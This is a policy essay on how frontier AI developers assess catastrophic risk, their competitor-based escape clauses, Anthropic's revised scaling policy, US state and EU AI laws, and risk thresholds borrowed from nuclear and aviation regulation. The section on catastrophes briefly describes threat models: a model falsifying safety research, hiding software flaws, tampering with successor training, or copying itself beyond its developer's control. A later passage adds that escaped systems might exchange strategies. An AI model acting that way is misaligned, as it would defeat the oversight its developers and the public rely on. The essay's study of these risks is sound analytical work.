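# Policy responses to the risk that every frontier AI developer is doing something unacceptably dangerous

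## Who builds frontier AI and how its dangers are reported

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Several of these companies think their models could one day contribute to a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI. They publish how likely they think this is and what they do about it, but keep most of the underlying evidence private. Since 2025, a few governments have made parts of this practice a legal duty. These laws mostly require disclosure, and don't specify what should happen when a developer discloses that the danger is high and continues anyway.

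Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, allows the company to continue its work even if it concludes that AI systems such as its own impose a high level of risk across the industry. The company may justify this partly on the ground that competitors' systems would pose much of that risk anyway. It must then publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and one designated officer normally approve such a report, but in this case the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints part of the board, must approve it too. The policy cannot oblige anyone outside the company to respond.

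Anthropic did not need this clause for its first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, which rated each of the four dangers it examined as low or very low. The August edition was less reassuring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

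The idea of an open admission is older than the present policy. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, helped METR design the first policies of this kind. Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that METR's original proposal allowed a cautious developer to keep building more powerful models if reckless rivals would otherwise pull ahead, provided it told its employees, its board and the state authorities that its work was "no longer safe". Karnofsky would tone that language down today, because a developer may spend a long time in what he calls a grey zone, unable to show that the risk is either low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

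An admission of this sort would also concern other companies, because the finding that triggers the clause is about systems *such as* Anthropic's, which other companies also build.

### The developers

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, Elon Musk's AI company) also train large models, as do Microsoft and Amazon, which sell computing power to other developers as well. Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The best of these are some months behind the leading American models. Public models are an imperfect guide to how developers compare, since the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released.

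### The catastrophes they fear

Developers worry most consistently about weapons. Anthropic separates two cases. In one, a model substantially helps people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. In the other, a model replaces the few world-leading specialists (Anthropic guesses hundreds) whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon whose effects could equal or exceed those of COVID-19.

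A second fear is that attackers will use AI to automate large cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. People disagree about whether the attacks that are feared would count as a catastrophe. Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the core dangers in its reports. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this odd because he thinks a developer has to deal with such attacks in practice, even if they fall short of catastrophe on their own.

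The third danger comes from the AI system itself. Developers already use their models to write code, generate training data and run experiments. A model with that much access could falsify safety research, hide flaws in software, tamper with the training of its successors, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. Anthropic calls the general problem misalignment, roughly a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its makers intended. In February the company counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings among the possible causes, but by August it had excluded them. Mowshowitz objects to the exclusion because a system pursuing its own goal can do a great deal of harm incidentally.

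The last danger on the list is the automation of AI research. If AI systems can do the work of the people who build them, each generation may produce the next one faster, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic sets its threshold at the point where its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or where automation plausibly accounts for a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Such acceleration could upset the balance of power between states even if humans remained fully in charge. It would also bring every other danger on the list sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them.

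Not all the companies work from this list. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR compared the published policies of twelve developers and found that weapons, cyberattacks and automated research were the most common concerns, while only some policies dealt with deceptive or self-replicating systems. Meta's policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Two developers may therefore both report low catastrophic risk after looking for different dangers.

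### Safety frameworks

The policies that METR compared are safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Their basic rule is that if a model can do X, the developer must put safeguard Y in place before training it further or releasing it. OpenAI, for instance, requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. If the capability is "Critical", it requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

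Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. Williams and Freund (2026) also counted twelve in March, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. None of the twelve is from mainland China.

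METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic's policy had both, but the company has since dropped its commitment to pause. Karnofsky, who led that revision, doubts that any frontier company would stop or slow down by much because of such a policy while its rivals continued. He has an obvious interest in the matter, but his remark reflects poorly on his own industry, so it should carry some weight.

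Karnofsky does credit the frameworks with a more modest effect, which is that a publicly declared goal gives staff in many departments a reason to cooperate. He believes Anthropic would never have made its models so resistant to misuse for weapons without such a goal. But he also says the old rules had the perverse effect of creating enormous pressure to conclude that a dangerous capability was absent, because finding it would have forced the company to stop. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure, though an outsider would have had trouble telling whether it had.

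### Risk reports

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer states how dangerous it judges its models to be and why it is going ahead. Anthropic introduced risk reports in February 2026 and has committed to publishing a new one every three to six months. System cards, which are older, each accompany a single model and deal mainly with its abilities and behaviour in tests. Anthropic's risk reports cover the company's activities as a whole, including every publicly released model and any unreleased models used internally that could add significantly to the danger from misalignment or automated research.

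For each danger, the company describes how the harm could come about, what its models can do, which safeguards are in place and how well they work. It then estimates the remaining risk. In the first report, Anthropic gave two such estimates, one of the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose, and one of the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The company must also say whether the benefits justify the risk, and explain any departure from the safeguards it described last time.

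Some of this information would not have come out otherwise. Mowshowitz was sceptical at first but changed his mind after reading the 186-page August report. In it, Anthropic disclosed several of its own errors and a model, reserved for internal use, that was somewhat more capable than its best public one. In March, Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

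Outside review could answer that complaint, but so far it does so only in part. Anthropic calls such review an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for it. Its policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. In April Anthropic also authorised its trust to request a review, but the trust had not done so when the August report came out.

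METR examined parts of that report anyway, on terms that varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the text. The agreement let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic removed nothing. For the section on automated research, METR saw extensive private data and published a longer study alongside its review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence in this study that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The public therefore knows what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but must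 take much of the rest on trust.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws under the same three headings: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

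California's law, SB 53, came first, in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that violates its own policy also violates the law, though it still writes the policy and may revise it. They must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify": companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, officials check the claims, and later laws can draw on what is revealed. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million but gives no authority the power to block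 a model.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, was stronger than California's law and would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment of March 2026 removed the ban on release and brought the Act, in the words of IAPP's *The new frontier*, "neatly into alignment with California". Developers will have to publish a framework much as in California, but they will have 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days, as Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

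Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Developers must also disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents and provide confidential channels for employees who raise concerns. An auditor under this law can contradict a company's account of itself, which nobody in California or New York has a statutory duty to do. But the Act does not require developers to get official permission before releasing a model.

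There is no federal equivalent. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress circulated a draft that would make the three states' approach national law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

The European Union has gone further, at least on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Companies may sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories write a safety framework with measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model must not yet have reached, and submit a safety report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. Much of this information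 goes only to the regulator. Under Article 93, the Commission may also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that the American state laws lack. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

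## One developer's risk, its marginal risk and the risk from the whole sector

A developer that goes ahead because its rivals would do so anyway is making a claim about its marginal risk, the amount its actions add to total risk given what its rivals do. Its absolute risk is the chance that its own systems cause a catastrophe, whatever others do. A company can truthfully report a high absolute risk and a marginal risk near zero. People outside the industry have most reason to care about sector-wide risk, the chance of catastrophe from all frontier developers taken together, and they cannot work that out from either figure.

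### The arithmetic

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose five developers each run a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that these risks are independent, so a disaster at one company makes a disaster at another neither more nor less likely. Each company has a 98% chance of avoiding disaster. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times over, or about 90.4%, which leaves a sector-wide risk of 9.6%. If p1, p2 and so on stand for the developers' absolute risks, the general formula is:

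R = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)...

If one of the five shuts down and nothing else changes, the other four still pose a total risk of 7.8%, so the departed company's marginal risk was about 1.8 percentage points. (This is slightly less than 2 because another developer might have caused a catastrophe anyway.) But if the company's customers move to the other four, and the extra users and revenue raise each one's risk to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6% and the shutdown has not made anyone safer.

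Each of the five companies could make the same calculation and correctly report that its marginal risk was zero. A regulator who added up the five reports would get zero, even though the sector had nearly a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The calculation may be a good reason for one company not to leave on its own, but it is irrelevant to whether all five should continue.

Rivals can also respond in a way that makes a company's marginal risk larger than its absolute risk. Suppose the other four companies would each run a 2% risk if left alone, but cut corners to catch up with a leader and run 2.5% instead. If the leader's own risk is 2%, the sector-wide risk is 11.4% with the leader and 7.8% without it. The leader's marginal risk is therefore about 3.7 points, almost twice the risk from its own systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier,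 Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, since they tend to copy whatever is attracting recruits and customers. He believes that Anthropic's existence lowers the overall risk, which would make its marginal risk negative. Testing Anthropic's models cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how other companies behave.

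A risk limit for the whole sector is much stricter than the same limit for one company. To hold the sector to 2%, five developers with equal and independent risks would each have to stay near 0.4%, and ten would each have to stay near 0.2%.

All of this changes if the risks are not independent. At the extreme, the entire risk might come from a single flaw in a method that every developer uses. If there is a 2% chance that the flaw exists and leads to catastrophe, the sector-wide risk is close to 2%, however many companies there are. That is lower than the 9.6% for independent risks, but one developer could leave or repair its own models without reducing the total, so its marginal risk would be zero even if no customer moved. If there is instead a 1% chance of disaster from a shared flaw and a separate 1% chance from each company's own mistakes, the total is 5.9%, and one company's departure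 would reduce it to 4.9%. The real mixture of shared and separate risks is unknown, and it also affects how much we can infer about other developers from one developer's admission.

### What developers have allowed themselves

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed an escape clause that would let a careful developer with reckless rivals continue scaling, or building more powerful models. The developer would first have to believe that its rivals posed an unacceptably high risk, and exhaust other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would also have to admit that further scaling was no longer safe, describe the danger as immediate rather than hypothetical, and keep working with the authorities on limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

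Companies mostly adopted something looser. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), examined the frameworks in force in October 2025. At least six of the thirteen organisations with a published framework referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The count includes Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute. Companies revise these documents often, so the details below hold only for that date.

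Anthropic's original clause, from September 2023, was narrower than METR's. It applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions only in consultation with the government. In October 2024 it widened the clause so that an emergency was no longer required. It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It would still have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

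In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. If two companies had this clause, neither could use it to drop below the other's safeguards, but a careless third company could still lead both to lower theirs almost to its own level.

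In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September but kept a narrower version for security. Under that version, it may protect a model less strictly against theft if publicly available models with much the same capabilities have weaker protection.

Meta didn't need an escape clause because its definition of danger already took other models into account. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means that two companies could release equally dangerous models on the same day and neither would be critical, since an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the definition in practice.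 Microsoft and Amazon used vaguer wording about the help a model gives beyond what existing tools offer, and those tools might include competitors' models.

None of the clauses quoted in the brief repeats METR's advice that a company should tell its board and the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe.

### When the argument from marginal risk holds

The reasoning behind these clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, safeguards on an equally capable model cost money and may protect nobody. Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is often worth measuring. It is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how likely they are. But they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. Unlike the models available in 2023, that baseline can change, and it may become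 more dangerous partly because the competitor is judging its own model against the developer's.

Other industries rarely accept such comparisons. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Their nearest parallel is pathogen research, where another laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. Unlike AI developers, however, those laboratories operate under strict official oversight.

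To use the argument properly, a developer has to show that a rival's model has a dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. All three are difficult to show. Developers struggle to assess even their own models, as Anthropic did when it tightened its weapons safeguards in May 2025. For a competitor's model, a developer may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or flattering. Outsiders cannot see many of the safeguards, which companies have reasons to keep confidential. A developer under commercial pressure is also likely to overrate its own precautions and underrate its rival's. Joint evaluations could help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have carried out at least one.

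Even if the developer gets the comparison right, whether the total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, it stays the same only if attackers know that the rival's model can help them and can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues question both conditions, because attackers may simply use the best-known model, and switching to an open model may require hardware and technical skill that they lack. Attackers must also gain nothing by using the two models together, which Williams and colleagues think unlikely because models have different strengths. Harm from combining models might not show up in either company's own tests, in which case the total risk could be higher than the sum of the risks they report.

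The harm from accidents depends on the number of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice or encourages suicide, a second chatbot that does the same will reach more people, and the first does nothing to protect them from it. The marginal-risk argument is weaker still for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could roughly double the chance of an escape. Several escaped systems might also exchange code or strategies and become harder to contain than any one of them alone.

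The argument therefore works only in a fairly narrow set of cases. The clearest is probably protection against theft when a model with the same capabilities is already free to download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the protected one. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to allow developers to compare their models with open ones for this purpose, but they find it unclear whether the Code allows the same comparison for safety measures.

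Even an accurate comparison can lead to a bad result if every developer keeps making it. Developers may lower their safeguards to match the least responsible one so that they don't fall behind. Or safeguards may decline gradually. In the invented example, suppose each of the five independent developers lets its risk rise from 2% to 2.5%. Each decision adds less than half a percentage point to the total, but together they raise it from 9.6% to 11.9%. After three more such rounds, each developer is at 4% and the sector is at 18.5%. Williams and colleagues do not report any company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses, so this is a prediction based on incentives.

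Courts in some countries can hold a company liable for harm that would have happened without it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill regardless of its precautions, but these courts would still hold all five liable. An AI developer might face a similar claim, especially if it had recognised a danger, put safeguards in place and later weakened them because a competitor had none.

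### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic's old escape clause was an exception to a stricter rule. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that language. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors did not match it, but now starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

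Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. Version 3.4 was still current on December 2, when Anthropic last updated its web page on the policy. The revisions mostly concern capability thresholds, the scope of risk reports and outside review. The revision most relevant to competitors came in April, when Anthropic made explicit that it may pause development even when the policy does not require it.

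Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists, for each dangerous capability, what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. The two are close for models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep or improve its existing protections and expects to meet the industry-wide standard too. It also expects to meet the industry-wide standard for misaligned systems.

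The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is wider for the most advanced capabilities. To keep well-resourced groups from using AI to develop novel weapons, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security that could resist theft by a state. It promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as they are now and cover more kinds of misuse, and that it will advise policymakers. Once AI can automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models have no dangerous goals and that even a malicious insider could not use them to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and an externally reviewed risk report. Anthropic does not say that it expects to meet the industry-wide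 standard in either case. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, infers that it presumably does not.

If Anthropic finds a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead even *partly* by marginal risk, its risk report must include the comparison with competitors and the account of benefits and advocacy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a *major* role in the decision. If the executives considered its role minor, they could publish the comparison and proceed without that approval, and the board and the trust would receive the report afterwards, as they normally do.

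Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company may be unable to avoid the risks that its rivals create, but a government with authority over all of them might be able to, and so might the companies if they agreed to pause together. Compared with METR's original advice, the new rule makes the admission more public but the conditions easier to meet. Anthropic has to list the steps it took to encourage regulation, but it does not have to show that it has run out of alternatives.

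In an appendix, Anthropic describes three situations in which its competitors' position would commit it to do more. It defines these situations using the term "highly capable", which means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has developed a highly capable model, or will do so imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can. This duty ends when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
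- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. It must match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar or lower cost. It must make a significant effort to match it but does not have to delay anything.

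Mowshowitz notes that the most likely situation is missing, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with weaker safety measures. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead in that case. A single careless rival could put Anthropic in this position, because its duty to match careful competitors applies only if all the relevant ones are careful. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

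The appendix has become less hypothetical since it was written. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had said it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, met the same threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the filing covers the company's research as a whole, while the earlier document covers a single model. But the duties of a leader also apply to models that Anthropic will *imminently* develop. If the filing means that a model that meets the threshold is close, whether the company must hold back may depend on what it believes about its competitors.

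### The dispute over the change

Anthropic presents the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the responsible ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore doesn't think the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer to slow down if the others did too. If he is right, promises to be careful as long as others are careful won't do much, because at least one company would have to be forced to stop.

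Karnofsky mainly objects that the old policy set goals nobody could reach in time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The policy seemed to require protection against theft by states at that point, and he saw no plausible way to achieve this so soon without pausing, potentially for years. Staff could either attempt projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope the thresholds were further away. He thinks people work better towards ambitious but achievable goals, much as a runner gets a better time by trying to beat a personal record than the world record. Anthropic therefore moved its goals into a separate roadmap, which it can change without the threat of a pause.

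Karnofsky expects that in the present political climate a pause by Anthropic alone would lead people to take the danger less seriously, although some had hoped it would serve as an alarm. Anthropic would probably have to stop well before it had convincing evidence of danger, so it would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He accepts that stopping alone could be right in some future circumstances but does not believe that anyone can specify them well enough in advance. He also did not want Anthropic to keep its old promises until the last moment, because if it had dropped them just as they became burdensome, other developers might have concluded that such commitments were disposable.

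Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion more reluctantly. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report that calls the risk unacceptably high but defends the release will not provoke the same reaction. In their view, a company that believes the core problem is collective action should be pressing harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

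One of their arguments for the change is weaker than it looks, because the new policy leaves in place the incentive they object to. They are right that if Anthropic had kept its old promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. But under the new policy, a company that has found a high risk across the industry still needs a reason to continue, and low marginal risk is the reason for which the policy provides a procedure.

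Karnofsky's critics were angrier about the broken promise. Several said Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding, and people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky acknowledges that the company was responsible for giving this impression, but he has seen few specifics about who promised what. The old policy's opening summary committed the company not to proceed without adequate safeguards, but a footnote weakened that commitment, so anyone who read only the summary had good reason to feel misled.

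Another critic argued that caution is a matter of what a company does, and that a company that decides to keep up with a reckless rival may end up doing the same things at the same speed. The claim that careful developers must stay in the race for safety's sake then becomes hard to test, because good intentions are the main thing that still sets the company apart from its rival. Anthropic can reply that it has not lowered its existing safeguards, and Williams and Freund confirmed this when they examined version 3.0.

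Mowshowitz doubts that the new arrangements could stop a dangerous release. He finds no check that a model must pass before Anthropic deploys it. The industry-wide standards call for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but presumably Anthropic would decide whether its own argument was strong enough. He would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own arguments either. He recognises that the obvious alternative, a government veto over releases, could give officials enormous leverage over the companies, and he has no solution. Karnofsky argues that the old rules created pressure to find models safe. Mowshowitz takes up a criticism of this point, which is that a company's experiment in self-governance has failed if it cannot trust itself to measure a danger honestly when the result might force it to stop.

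European rules may make the policy harder to use. Developers that sign the Code of Practice commit to proceeding only if they determine that their model's systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic could try to reconcile this commitment with a high industry-wide risk by arguing that its own model adds little to that risk. That argument would depend on a comparison with competitors, and Williams and colleagues found the status of such comparisons under the Code unclear.

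*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This is some evidence against the view that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. It does not refute Karnofsky, who was talking about development, because a company can withhold a model from the public while training its successor. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The policy does not commit Anthropic to stop when a less careful competitor is close behind.

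## What makes a risk unacceptable, and who decides

Whether Anthropic or any other developer should stop depends on how much risk is too much. People accept a small chance of death whenever they drive, and governments license nuclear plants knowing that a bad accident is possible. Someone has to choose a test for when a risk is unacceptable, and the same risk can pass one test and fail another.

### Four tests applied to one case

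Suppose an AI system carries a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would kill a million people, and also helps researchers find treatments that save 50,000 lives a year. These figures are invented. The risk amounts to an average of 10,000 deaths a year, although most years would pass without any. Over a decade, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10%.

A fixed numerical limit allows an activity only if the chance of a specified harm over a specified period stays below a set figure, however useful the activity is. If the limit for a disaster of this size were one in a million a year, the system would exceed it by a factor of ten thousand. But the same system could pass if the regulator limited each person's risk instead. If the victims could be any of the world's eight billion people, each person's chance of dying in the disaster would be about 1 in 800,000 a year, far below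 the risk of dying on the roads.

A risk-benefit test allows an activity if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. The system saves 50,000 lives a year and kills an average of 10,000 people, so it passes unless a safer system could find most of the same treatments. The result also depends on whether a million deaths at once are worse than a million deaths in separate accidents. In 1980 the expert committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed giving large accidents slightly more weight, with a coefficient of 1.2, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). Used as an exponent, that coefficient makes a million deaths count as about 15.8 million. The system's average yearly toll then becomes 158,000, which exceeds the 50,000 lives it saves, so it fails the test.

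A third approach requires the operator to make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost too much for the risk it removes. The NRC's advisers suggested spending up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death, after the extra weighting. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the invented disaster, saving 5,000 lives a year on average. Even without the weighting, the developer would have to add it if it cost up to $25 billion a year. But if no such safeguard existed, this test alone would let the system run with a 1% chance of disaster. The committee intended the test as a way to require further improvements at plants that already met fixed limits.

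Finally, a consent test allows a developer to expose people to a risk only if they understand it and have agreed to bear it. On a strict reading, one person's refusal would be enough to block an AI system, and the same rule would block most power stations. A looser version lets a legislature agree on behalf of its citizens. But patients waiting for a treatment might want a different decision from healthy people, and a disaster that crossed borders would kill people who had no vote in that country.

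### Limits for nuclear plants and aircraft

Congress told nuclear regulators in 1954 to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and left them to work out what that meant. They had no numerical safety goals for three decades. Until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from the common type of reactor, so engineers designed for hypothetical accidents, using conservative assumptions. Pressure for an explicit standard grew after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

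The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The NRC also uses two simpler benchmarks. The chance of severe damage to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation, and the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be below 1 in 1,000,000. If each of America's roughly 95 reactors had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage per year, the country would average about one such accident every hundred years.

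The NRC uses these figures to help judge whether its detailed engineering rules are strict enough, not to decide whether a plant gets a licence. Operators have to comply with the rules themselves. In 1990 the commissioners judged the estimates too uncertain for licensing decisions, and the NRC later restated that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits. The NRC never settled what counts as a large release. Its staff concluded in 1993 that any definition, combined with the one-in-a-million figure, would be far stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent.

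Civil aviation comes closer to a true numerical limit. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A manufacturer should show that the probability of each such failure is on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. A failure that would seriously injure or kill only a few passengers may have a probability of up to about one in ten million per flight hour.

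The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the one-in-a-billion figure from a limit for the whole aircraft. System failures should cause fewer than one accident in ten million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failures that could cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that, or one in a billion flight hours.

The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, because the data and methods behind the calculation are uncertain. Engineers must assume that any one part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is. Standard calculations can miss design errors in complex electronics and software, so the FAA and manufacturers add structured checks on how engineers specified, built and tested those systems.

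### Why these figures transfer poorly to AI

Aircraft parts, pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their reliability, even though whole aircraft and reactors rarely fail. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and there is no agreed list of component failures that would together cause one. It is also unclear what unit should replace the flight hour or reactor-year. A developer may run many copies of a model at once and replace it within months, before anyone could collect a useful record.

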